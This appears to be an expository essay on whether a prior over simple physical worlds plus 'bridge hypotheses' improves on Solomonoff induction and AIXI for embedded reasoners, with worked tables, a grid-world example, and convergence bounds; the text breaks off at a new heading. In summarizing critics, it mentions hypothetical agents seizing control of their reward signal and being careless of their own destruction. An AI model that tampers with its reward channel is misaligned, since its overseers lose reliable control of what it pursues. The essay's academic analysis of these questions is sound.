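# Can a prior over simple physical worlds improve on Solomonoff induction for a reasoner that may be changed?

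## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting data, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats everything a reasoner observes as one long string of symbols. It considers every computer program whose output matches the string so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their outputs to predict what comes next. No computer can carry it out in full, but its admirers regard it as the ideal standard for judging practical learning methods. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

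The dispute concerns reasoners that are physical objects, such as a robot that reasons with a chip. Heat can flip bits in the chip, an engineer can rewrite the program on it, and a falling weight can smash it. A robot that follows Solomonoff induction in effect looks for a program that outputs its data. The critics want it to look for a simple world that contains something with its data. Most of the time the two approaches lead to much the same forecasts. The forecasts may differ when the world acts on the robot itself, because only the second approach requires the robot's hypotheses to include its own place in the world.

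### The universal prior

Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program, and write l(p) for the length of program p in bits. The universal prior gives each finite bit string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

If the machine reads fair coin flips instead of a chosen program, any particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. The sum includes only programs none of which is the beginning of another, because otherwise the weights could add up to more than one. After seeing x, a reasoner predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability M(x0)/M(x).

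A toy machine with only four programs is enough to follow an update by hand. Suppose the data arrive as 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight at the start | Share after 0 | Share after 01 | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 010101… forever | 8/64 | 8/15 | 8/11 | 8/9 |
| B | 4 bits | 000000… forever | 4/64 | 4/15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 bits | 011011… forever | 2/64 | 2/15 | 2/11 | 0 |
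| D | 6 bits | 0101, then nothing more | 1/64 | 1/15 | 1/11 | 1/9 |

All four programs print 0 first, so the first bit removes none of them and M(0) is 15/64. The second bit removes B, which leaves M(01) at 11/64, so the predictor had given that bit a probability of 11/15. The third bit removes C, and the fourth removes nothing. For the fifth bit, A prints 0 and D keeps running without printing anything. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of 8/9 to 0, zero to 1, and the remaining 1/9 to the data stopping.

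Updating here only deletes programs that contradict the data. After four bits, A is still eight times as heavy as D, because both programs printed the same four bits. Evidence can change the odds between two programs only once their outputs differ. Much of the dispute depends on this. If a reasoner has never been damaged, its data fit programs in which it will be damaged and programs in which it won't equally well, so the prior alone sets the odds between them.

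Mathematicians call a probability assignment with such a shortfall a semimeasure. The probability of x must be at least the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1. On a real universal machine, anyone can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−l(p)) whenever a program p prints a string beginning with x. The running total only rises, and it approaches M(x), but there is no general way to tell how much is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something later. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a lower semicomputable function as one that a computation can approximate from below in this way.

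No predictor that a computer can run is universal. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at every step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, worked instead with the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which does contain a universal member. Up to a constant factor, M is a weighted average of every semimeasure in the class, so its hypotheses include biased coins and noisy physics as well as deterministic programs. Sterkenburg doubts that moving to this larger class succeeds, because a generalized form of Putnam's argument applies to it too. This doubt does not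 concern bodies or chips, and most of the critics of Solomonoff induction discussed below set it aside.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a small K because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a K close to a million. Each extra bit needed to write down a hypothesis halves its starting weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, since a program for one machine runs on another with a translator in front of it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that such invariance theorems hold both for K and for the prediction bounds of Solomonoff induction.

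### AIXI, and where it stands

Solomonoff's predictor makes predictions but does not act. In 2000, Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent that does, called AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes at length. Decision theory already covered an agent that knows the true probabilities of its surroundings, and Hutter replaced those probabilities with a universal prior.

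AIXI works in a cycle. At step t it outputs an action a_t, for instance a motor command to a robot arm. The environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward r_t, which is a number. AIXI then deletes every environment program that would have returned different percepts in response to the actions so far. From the rest it computes which next action leads to the highest expected total reward up to some final step m, and the cycle starts again. The prior over environments is

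ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p that read the actions a_1…a_t and print the percepts e_1…e_t,

where a program must print each percept before it reads the next action. The rule for choosing is

a_t = the action that maximizes Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m).

These two formulas contain the boundary that the two sides argue over. The double bar in the first separates percepts, which the programs must produce, from actions, which the programs receive as free input, so no program has to account for where the actions come from. In the second, the sums range over all possible future percepts, but the future actions come only from the "max" signs. The formula has no term for a future in which something other than this rule picks the action at step t+5. An environment program can ignore its action input or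 swap one action for another, as the defenders emphasize, but in the formula AIXI still chooses by the same rule at every later step.

AIXI also cannot find an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses. A computer can run each hypothesis or at least approximate it from below, but AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the agent as made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. Researchers call a reasoner Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, if its hypotheses place its own computation outside the world and connect the two only through fixed inputs and outputs. An embedded reasoner is a physical part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter accept the label "Cartesian dualist" for the original AIXI and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing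 that the game is computing the player.

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It searches only for the best decision program that is at most l bits long and needs at most t computing steps per cycle. The search takes on the order of t times 2^l steps, which exceeds 10^300 for programs of 1,000 bits. AIXItl therefore runs over the time limit it sets for those programs by an enormous factor, so none of them can run AIXItl within that limit. Critics like to use it as an example because, unlike AIXI, it could exist inside a large enough computable universe, so they can ask what would happen to it there.

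### Critics and defenders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised an early form of the objection on a mailing list in 2003. Yudkowsky argued that there must be a fair and physically possible challenge that rational thought can solve and AIXItl cannot. Rob Bensinger made the case more fully in a series of posts for the web forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014, partly to explain Yudkowsky's views. The forum now hosts the posts as a sequence, *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020). The critics want to solve the problem of naturalized induction, which is how to define inductive reasoning for a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its own hypotheses as parts of the physical world.

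Critics object that Solomonoff induction allows only one rigid link between world and experience, in which the reasoner senses whatever the program writes on its output tape. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that the reasoner therefore cannot be uncertain about which physical events its sensations are, and so cannot learn that a blow to a particular chip would alter or end them. A person who sees others suffer brain damage concludes that the same could happen to anyone with a brain, including the observer. On Bensinger's account, AIXI could model every one of those brains correctly and still draw no conclusion about itself. Bensinger expects such an agent to be careless of its own destruction, to seize control of its reward signal, and to fail to see why it should upgrade its own hardware. The proposed remedy is for the reasoner to look for "the simplest lawful universe in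 which its available data is likely to come about", and to combine each such universe with bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to which experiences.

Bensinger admitted that the proposal was informal. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue, and near its end the fictional defender of AIXI objects that nobody has done the mathematical work to show that a prior over simple universes plus simple bridges leads to better results. The critic calls this worry completely reasonable, and argues by analogy that because humans do not drop anvils on their own heads, some better way of reasoning presumably exists. This is weak evidence, and one parent replied in the comments that small children would make exactly this kind of mistake if adults did not watch them. Bensinger also lists the choice of a reasonable prior for bridge hypotheses among the unsolved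 parts of the problem.

Defenders answer that a predictor can learn whatever matters about itself without being specially designed to. Another commenter argued that if naturalized induction is a computer program, it is by definition already among AIXI's hypotheses. On this view, interference doesn't need a new kind of hypothesis either. One of three anonymous AIXI specialists whom Bensinger consulted pointed out that an environment in which action 1 starts to have the effect of action 2 after step 718 is just another computable environment. According to a commenter who had discussed the question with Hutter, Hutter thinks the agent will build a model of its body by watching itself act through its own camera, as people see their own hands when they write. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, concedes that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but considers them too informal, and expects that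 a very small change to AIXI will overcome or at least patch the problem. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers usually assume, but have not proved, that the most direct embedded variant of AIXI fails.

The argument that every program is already in the mixture is sound, but it leaves open how much weight the naturalized program has when its predictions would matter. Bensinger replied that for every program that models the reasoner's body realistically, there will be simpler ones that fit the past data equally well and then make unrealistic predictions. Programs A and D show how this can happen, but nobody has shown that it must happen for a realistic physical model that has already predicted a great deal of data correctly.

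Nate Soares, also of MIRI, took a narrower position in the 2014 discussions. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating from one particular prior, so Soares saw a "priors problem" rather than an "induction problem". In this view, the updating works very well, but the simplicity of programs may be the wrong starting point. Soares expressly declined to claim that the updating rule could never learn facts about the reasoner's own hardware. Treating the dispute as one about priors is probably the most useful way to state it, because it makes the two sides comparable. Both use Bayes' rule, but they differ over the weights before the first observation. Bensinger went further and called the limits of Solomonoff induction structural, but Bensinger's remedy was also a prior.

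### Four meanings of "better"

Comparing two priors requires a standard, and the participants have used at least four, often without saying which.

Lower long-run loss is the standard with the most theorems behind it. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened, which is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that if a mixture assigns a predictor the weight w, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most −log w. If the weight is 2^(−100), the difference is at most 100 bits, whether there are a million predictions or a billion. By this standard, a prior over simple worlds can reduce loss hardly at all compared with Solomonoff induction, provided that the prior is lower semicomputable.

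Lower loss at the start can still matter. A hundred bits is a large loss for a reasoner with little data, equivalent to seeing ten separate events that it had given odds of about a thousand to one against. Some events also leave no time to recover. Suppose that D was the true source in the toy example. The predictor gave the silence after the fourth bit a probability of 1/9, which adds about 3.2 bits to its loss, once. Log loss treats this as a minor error, however much depended on the prediction. So a bridge prior could be equal to the universal prior in the limit and still be worth having during the first week, or when someone opens the robot's case.

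The reasoner may also hold correct or incorrect beliefs about events it will not observe. Suppose two programs print the same data forever, but one computes a world that continues after the robot's destruction and the other computes a world that vanishes at that moment. No score based only on the data can distinguish them. Whether this is a defect depends on what beliefs are for. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter and the models behind them do not. Bensinger wants an agent that cares about the state of the outside world, and that agent needs correct beliefs about what happens to other people after its own camera stops working. An agent that maximizes a reward signal does not need such beliefs, so the two camps can disagree about whether the example shows a defect.

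Most of the thought experiments are about choosing better actions, and guarantees about prediction help little with that. Leike and Hutter found that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI. An unlucky choice of universal machine adds only a constant to a predictor's error bound, but it can make the agent misbehave drastically. This is because a predictor receives its data whatever it predicts, while an agent must act to get some of its data. If the prior wrongly makes AIXI expect that opening a certain door is fatal, AIXI never opens the door and never discovers the mistake. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, so this kind of optimality does not rule out any policy. An agent can also get bad results when all its forecasts are correct.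 AIXItl controls only its output channel, so if a reward depends on how its program is written, as in two games that Soares devised, a better prior does not help it get that reward.

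## A creature in a grid world: simple laws plus bridge hypotheses

Bensinger introduced bridge hypotheses with an imaginary creature, Cai, that lives in a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of tiles that change state in steps, and each tile's changes depend only on the tiles next to it. Cai believes that its world is a closed grid of three tiles by three, that every tile is black, white or gray, and that Cai is the black tile in the middle. Nothing acts diagonally in this world, so Cai can sense only the tiles to its south, west, north and east. It sees each of these as a patch of cyan, yellow or magenta and has no direct view of the tile's shade. Cai therefore has to work out both which laws change the tiles and which shade corresponds to each color.

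### Two explanations of the same colors

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta, regardless of direction. Its laws are more complicated. Neighboring gray and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray tile on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile.

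Hypothesis B keeps only the rule that neighboring gray and white tiles exchange shades. To fit the data, it needs an odd bridge hypothesis in which the colors match the shades as in A, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

Applying the rules by hand gives the following histories. The bottom row stays black throughout, and a gray tile that touches two white ones turns both gray.

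| Glance | Colors seen (south, west, north, east) | Top row / middle row under A | Top row / middle row under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | white, white, white / white, Cai, gray | the same |
| 2 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | white, white, gray / white, Cai, white | the same |
| 3 | cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | white, black, white / white, Cai, gray | white, gray, white / white, Cai, gray |
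| 4 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | white, white, gray / white, Cai, white | gray, white, gray / white, Cai, white |
| 5 (forecast) | A: cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; B: cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta | white, black, white / white, Cai, gray | white, gray, white / gray, Cai, gray |

The hypotheses first differ at the third glance. Under A, the northern tile has turned black, while under B it is gray and Cai's northern sense misreports it. Under B, the gray then spreads to the upper left corner, where Cai can't see it, and reaches the western tile at the fifth glance. A predicts yellow there and B predicts magenta, so their disagreement about Cai's senses leads to different predictions about the world. One more glance would rule out at least one hypothesis, but until then only the prior can decide between them.

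### The prior as a formula

Bensinger described the proposed prior in words. The most direct way to write it down is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−K(u)) · 2^(−K(b given u)), where the sum runs over all pairs of a universe u and a bridge b such that applying b to u yields x.

Here u stands for a universe's laws and starting state, and b is a program that reads the history of u and prints a stream of experiences, which must begin with the data x. K(b given u) is the length of the shortest program that produces b when u is available. If the laws of the grid define "tile" and "north of", the bridge can therefore use these notions without defining them again. The weights of all universes add up to at most one, as do the weights of all bridges for any one universe, so the total cannot exceed one.

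Suppose, for illustration, that A's laws take 60 bits and its bridge 10, while B's laws take 20 bits and its bridge 55. A then takes 70 bits in total and B takes 75, so the odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1, in favor of A. If there were no other candidates, Cai should expect yellow in the west with a probability of about 97%.

That result depends on penalizing each bit of the bridge hypothesis exactly as much as each bit of the laws. The next table varies the penalty per bridge bit and keeps the data the same.

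| Price of one bridge bit, in law bits | Cost of A | Cost of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | about a trillion to 1 for B |
| 1/2 | 65 | 47.5 | about 185,000 to 1 for B |
| 8/9 | 68.9 | 68.9 | even |
| 1 | 70 | 75 | 32 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 80 | 130 | about a quadrillion to 1 for A |

Counting each bit of a bridge's description as 8/9 of a bit is enough to erase A's lead, and counting it as half a bit makes B nearly certain. Changing the universal machine could also erase the lead, since that can easily shift a description by five bits. Counting bridge bits as less than a full bit has a mathematical problem. The number of bridges that take n bits to describe grows almost as fast as 2^n, so if each gets a weight of 2^(−n/2), the weights add up to infinity and no longer form a prior. Anyone who counts bridge bits this way therefore has to restrict the set of bridges as well. Counting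 each bit as more than one bit doesn't create this problem.

Bensinger saw a danger in allowing bridges too much complexity and in allowing them too little. If bridges can be too complicated, a reasoner can justify believing that the universe is a single apricot, each of whose atoms has its own bridge to some elaborate experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the reasoner will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, because then the bridge need only state that whatever exists is experienced. Bensinger did not specify how to weigh the two kinds of complexity against each other. A follow-up post, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" and concedes that designers might get the penalties for one kind of hypothesis wrong relative to the other. Later forum discussions raised the idea of penalizing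 laws for their length and bridges for their computing time. The laws of physics may well be short to write down but take an enormous amount of computation to run, while a bridge from a brain to its experiences ought to be quick to compute even if it is long.

### What a bridge has to do

As described so far, Cai is still a Cartesian reasoner. A single black tile cannot carry out all this reasoning, so either Cai thinks outside the grid or the grid has finer structure than Cai supposes. Bensinger therefore redrew the world as a nine-by-nine grid and made Cai the central block of nine tiles, with a sensor tile on the left side and a motor tile on the right. The bridge has to link Cai's experiences to the states of the sensor and motor, and Cai can conclude that its actions will no longer track its surroundings if something crushes the sensor.

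Bensinger thinks that even a reasoner that knows all of physics needs a bridge hypothesis. If an AI put its own chip under a microscope and saw that every transistor has either a positive or a negative voltage, it would still have to find out which voltage is the 1 in its data and which is the 0. The gap is wider for a person, because the physical theory is about quantum fields and the experience is of seeing blue. The designers can't close the gap by writing the right rule into the machine, since they aren't certain of the rule themselves. The data can also come from inside the AI. For example, from a reading of how much memory is in use, the AI can infer that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory.

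Three kinds of change to the reasoner make the task harder.

A new sensor may give the reasoner data in a format it has never had. For example, Bensinger imagines a modification that would make Cai experience its surroundings as smells. A bridge hypothesis that only pairs each neighboring tile with a patch of color cannot predict this. A bridge hypothesis that refers to the hardware, such as the voltages arriving at a particular bank of memory, could predict the new format from a description of the sensor before anyone installs it.

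Memory loss is worse because it breaks the formula for P(x), in which the string x contains everything the reasoner has observed and can only grow. If a pill erases the reasoner's memory of yesterday, the string has a gap. The formula would have to compare the bridge's output with what the memory contains now, rather than with everything that ever reached the sensors.

After an engineer duplicates a robot, one universe contains two bodies that fit the same data. The bridge hypotheses "follow this body" and "follow that body" each need about one extra bit, so the reasoner gives them equal odds. With N copies and a plain numbering, each bridge needs an extra log₂ N bits and gets about 1/N of the original weight. Since there are N bridges, the universe keeps roughly the total weight it had with one robot. The odds can also be uneven, because "the original" may be a shorter description than "copy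 number 734", but it's far from obvious that anyone should expect to be the original for that reason.

Solomonoff induction's one fixed rule is that the reasoner senses whatever the program prints. To show what is wrong with this rule, Bensinger imagines two machines, Alice and Everett, that can only write bits onto each other's input tapes. Everett can send Alice any message, but it cannot edit Alice's program, alter its working memory or destroy it. A real volcano harms a robot by physically damaging it, not by feeding bad data to its sensors.

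The objection is stronger for memory loss than for new sensors or copies. A program can compute a whole universe, apply a complicated bridge to it and print the result. Such a program obeys the fixed rule and still predicts the smells from the new sensor, or the view from either copy's camera. For new sensors and copies, the dispute is therefore about how much weight such programs get. Whether the two priors differ by more than a constant factor is a separate, mathematical question. Memory loss shortens the data, and the standard theory has no operation for that.

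Bensinger wants to keep the distinction between data and world, but with adjustable connections between the two, and he uses a program from 1976 to show what can go wrong without the distinction. TALE-SPIN wrote stories by working out how characters would respond to their problems. In one story, Henry Ant falls into a river beside his friend Bill Bird, and the last words are "Gravity drowned." The program had a rule for characters who carry other characters, and it represented a fall in the same way, with gravity as the carrier, so gravity went into the river along with Henry. Bill rescued Henry, but gravity drowned because it could not swim and had no friends to rescue it. TALE-SPIN had too few categories to treat gravity as anything but a character. A reasoner with the same fault might look for the angular momentum of the string 000110, or infer from a sweet taste that sweetness is a property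 of objects apart from any taster. AIXI has the opposite fault, on Bensinger's account, because it puts experience and matter into separate categories connected only by the fixed rule.

### Earlier priors over universes

Schmidhuber put a simplicity prior on universes before Bensinger did. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) treats the entire history of a universe as one bit string and studies which prior probabilities such strings could have. Its main result is that, under fairly mild assumptions about the prior, a universe without a short description must have a low probability. Schmidhuber represents the observer with a property h, which equals 1 if a universe contains you and 0 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, among the universes that contain you, the probability that you are in universe x is proportional to the prior probability of x.

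This corresponds to a bridge prior that doesn't penalize complex bridges. A universe with one easily located copy of you gets no more weight than an equally simple one in which you are hidden among endless noise. Schmidhuber also proposed a "speed prior", which favors universes that are quick to compute as well as short to describe, and argued that it may be the most plausible choice. Under this prior, a very long future is improbable. For example, the chance that our universe goes on for 1,024 times its present age is no more than 1 in 1,024. So even people who agree to weight universes by simplicity have to choose a measure of simplicity before considering bridges.

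What goes wrong if finding the observer is free became the subject of a paper by Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. Write the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another: 110111001011… A tiny program prints this string, and it contains every finite pattern, including a complete digital film of our universe. As a theory of everything it is nearly as short as a theory can be, and it is useless for prediction. To find our universe in it, one has to supply the film. Hutter therefore proposed to choose, among the pairs that reproduce all past observations, the pair with the smallest value of

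Length(q) + Length(s),

where the program q generates the universe and the program s extracts the observer's data from it. In this measure the string of all numbers goes from the shortest theory to the longest.

Apart from the notation, this is the same rule used to compare A with B. Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, thus published the closest formal relative of the critics' proposal some years before Bensinger's posts. He also gives a historical example that parallels Cai's case. The geocentric model of the planets has complicated laws but a simple s, because astronomers observe from the Earth. The heliocentric model has simpler laws, but its s must convert positions around the Sun into positions in our sky. If both models fit perfectly, the heliocentric one wins only if it saves more bits in q than it adds in s. In Cai's case, B loses because it saves 40 bits in the laws but adds 45 bits in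 the bridge hypothesis.

Hutter also estimated how many bits it takes to specify an observer's location. There have been perhaps 3 × 10^22 stars, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. For the physics, Hutter guessed at a program of about 20,000 bytes that might shrink to a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Specifying the location therefore adds less than one percent to the length of the theory, so theories that place us at a random location in a huge universe can still rank above their rivals.

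The 111-bit estimate leaves out most of what a bridge hypothesis is supposed to contain. Listing stars, planets and people requires a program that can recognize them in a simulation of quantum fields. After finding the person, s must also turn the state of a nervous system into that person's data. Hutter assigns the observer's powers of perception to s, but the estimate does not cover them.

For universes with chance in them, the probability of the observations o becomes

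P(o) = Σ S(o given u) · Q(u), summed over universes u,

where Q gives the probability of each universe and S the probability of observing o in it. This looks much like the bridge prior. One difference is that Hutter selects the single best pair of Q and S, while the bridge prior averages over all pairs. The paper also contains a justification of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple theories. It assumes that our universe is a random draw from all programs, and shows that the simplest universe consistent with past observations then most likely gives correct forecasts. But for that argument Hutter restricts attention to observers who see their entire universe, so that s does no work. The argument thus supports the prior on laws and leaves the price of a bridge where it was. Nor does the model cover a damaged observer. The data form one string that keeps growing, and if the observer's life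 ends, zeros fill the rest.

### Starting from the observer instead

*Law without law* (2019), by the physicist Markus Müller, reverses the usual order of explanation by starting with only observer states instead of a universe. An observer state is a finite string of bits that represents everything an observer currently perceives and remembers. The single postulate is that the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and is given by Solomonoff's universal induction. Induction here is the law that determines what happens to the observer, whether or not the observer does any reasoning.

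Müller recovers the world through a theorem. For any computable probability law μ over bit strings, he proves that the observer's actual chances converge to those of μ in the long run with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). Solomonoff's convergence theorem shows that universal induction approaches μ on almost all sequences drawn from μ. These sequences form a set with probability 1 under μ, and the universal prior gives any set at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so this set has probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under the universal prior.

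When convergence happens, a short program generates the observer's experiences, and the observer can regard the computation as an external world. A "locator function" extracts the observer's state from the state of the computation. This function is a bridge, but it needs no prior of its own because it is part of whatever program generates the data. On this view, there may be no fact about whether Cai's northern tile was black or gray beyond which program keeps predicting Cai's colors.

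The theorem guarantees a probability of only about one in a million for a law of 20 bits, and practically nothing for a law of 16,000 bits. It favors simple laws over complicated ones, but Müller does not know whether convergence to some computable law is certain.

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, applies the view to questions that physical facts don't seem to settle. In one example, a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate their brain asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor answers that there is a human being now and will be a running program later, and that there is nothing else to know. No outside test could answer the patient's question, because the simulated person will report having woken up either way. Müller thinks the question is still a good one and that induction from the patient's present state answers it.

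For Müller, the number of physical copies does not determine the answer, whereas in the bridge prior every copy adds its own bridge. He concludes that nobody should bet on being a brain that formed by chance from cosmic noise, however many such brains exist, and that shutting down a simulation does not in general end the experiences of those inside it. The second conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who worries about a robot that ignores threats to its chip, and it comes close to the belief that Bensinger counts among AIXI's mistakes.

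Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026) assesses how much of this has been proved, and the revision withdraws several stronger claims from the first version. The rigorous results hold for the model in which states are growing bit strings. They do not establish that our world follows a computable law, or that an uploaded copy would be the same person. Because states in this model only ever gain bits, nothing in it can forget, which Sienicki calls the erasure problem. Müller acknowledges this limit and is looking for a more general version. Starting from the observer removes the need to decide how heavily to penalize bridge hypotheses, but it does not help with the pill that erases the memory of yesterday.

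### Does an agent need bridges at all?

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, asked Bensinger in the comments whether the problem might already be solved. In updateless decision theory, an agent treats its decision as a logical fact about what a certain algorithm outputs for a certain input. Logical facts have physical consequences. For example, we can predict from Fermat's Last Theorem that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one, whatever the computer is made of. An agent can likewise ask what would follow, in each universe it cares about, if its algorithm output X for input Y. The answer covers every body that runs the algorithm, including copies.

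The agent may be unsure whether some machine really runs its algorithm. Dai replied that one may also be unsure whether a machine is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, and that any generally intelligent system must handle this kind of uncertainty. A bridge hypothesis specific to agents and their experiences seemed unnecessary. Another participant described the method as theorem proving, in which the agent looks for proofs that a given universe turns out a certain way if the agent's algorithm has a certain pattern of inputs and outputs.

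Yudkowsky answered in the same thread that this might solve one aspect of the problem. The existing equation for updateless decision theory selects the best map from sensory inputs to actions, so it takes the format of the inputs as given. Dai saw no harm in that, since a preprocessor could turn any sensor's signals into a standard digital format. "Let's say you add a new sensor," Yudkowsky replied. "How do you remap?" One could treat the upgraded machine as a successor that the old one builds, but that requires a theory of how an agent can trust its successors, which was also an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky found it more natural to let an AI treat arbitrary events in its memory as observations, with a bridge hypothesis that specifies which events count.

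Yudkowsky also asked how an agent could identify the processes in a universe that are equivalent to itself. This seems the more serious difficulty, because Dai's method replaces the question "which physical events are my experiences?" with "which physical events are my algorithm running?", and the new question needs a precise criterion just as much. The bridge transform, a later construction from infra-Bayesian physicalism, is an attempt to supply one. Dai hoped that a good general theory of uncertainty about logical facts would deal with much of the rest, but agreed that the choice of a prior over universes was unsolved. So even if updateless decision theory can do without the factor 2^(−K(b given u)), its users still have to choose a weight for each universe.

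## Can Solomonoff induction copy any better predictor?

Suppose the critics write a program, R, that treats the robot's chip as part of the world and forecasts the robot's data well, including the odd data that arrive after somebody tampers with the robot. Defenders of Solomonoff induction can answer that the universal prior already contains R, because it contains every program, so Solomonoff induction will soon forecast about as well as R does. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics behind this answer. In an entry on Solomonoff induction for the website Arbital, he explains that the mixture of programs contains an exact copy of you, so Solomonoff induction makes only a bounded amount of error relative to you, even though the copy starts with a very low weight because you are complex.

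### Dominance and the bound on log loss

R gives probabilities, while the machine U runs on coin flips and prints bits. To connect the two, put a sampling routine in front of the description of R. The routine reads further coin flips and prints each bit with the probability that R gives it. If R gives the first bit a 3/4 chance of being 0, for example, the routine can read two flips and print 1 only when both come up heads. Let K(R) be the length of the description together with the routine. Coin flips spell out those bits with probability 2^(−K(R)), and the sampler then prints x with probability R(x). U can also print x in many other ways, so

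M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(R)) · R(x).

This property, called dominance, means that M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that R gives it. R's probabilities need not be exactly computable. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, notes that M dominates every semimeasure that a computation can approximate from below.

The bound on log loss follows in one step. Multiplying M's successive predictions for the bits of x gives M(x), so M's total loss on x is −log M(x). Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

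−log M(x) ≤ −log R(x) + K(R).

If R takes 500 bits to specify, M's total loss exceeds R's by at most 500 bits, on any data and after any number of steps. If R predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, so M's total loss is at most 500 bits.

| Probability that M gives to the bit that comes | Cost each time, at least | Most times this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or less | 0.0145 bits | about 34,500 |
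| 90% or less | 0.152 bits | about 3,300 |
| 50% or less | 1 bit | 500 |
| one in a thousand or less | about 10 bits | 50 |
| one in a million or less | about 20 bits | 25 |
| 2^(−500) | 500 bits | 1 |

The rows share a single budget, and the proof does not establish when M will use it up. A robot that receives a million bits a second might use all 500 in the first millisecond or still have most of them left after ten years.

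These counts depend on R being certain and right. If R sometimes errs, only the difference between the two totals has a limit, so M may do better than R for a while and later do worse by as much as its earlier lead plus 500 bits.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 covers the case in which the rival is the true source of the data. Call the source μ and suppose that it is a computable probability measure. Then

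E Σ (M(1 given the past) − μ(1 given the past))² ≤ ½ · K(μ) · ln 2,

where the sum runs over all steps and E is the average over data that μ generates. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives the right-hand side as an approximation. The original proof was for a version of M rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, and Peter Gács later extended it to M itself, with a larger constant.

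The theorem is close to the log-loss bound. In units of natural logarithms, M's expected extra loss at any step is at least twice the expected squared difference between the two probabilities. The extra losses add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2, so the squared differences add up to at most half of that, or about 173 for a source of 500 bits. On average, M's probability is therefore off by 0.5 or more on at most about 690 steps, and by 0.1 or more on at most about 17,300, even if the data go on forever. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) gives a similar bound for the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between forecasts. The expected number of steps with a gap of at least ε is at most (1/ε) · ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source.

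In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff recalls that he had no proof of this kind for years after inventing the method. In 1968 a journal asked him to review a paper by David Willis, which showed that the ratio of the correct probability to the estimated one approaches one on average, though individual estimates could still be far off. Solomonoff strengthened this result into the theorem above.

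The theorem doesn't apply if the data come from something other than R, even if R predicts them well. M's total loss still exceeds R's by at most K(R) bits, but M's predictions need not converge to R's. Sterkenburg points out that even two universal priors built on different machines fail to converge to the same predictions on some sequences.

### The bridge prior as a rival

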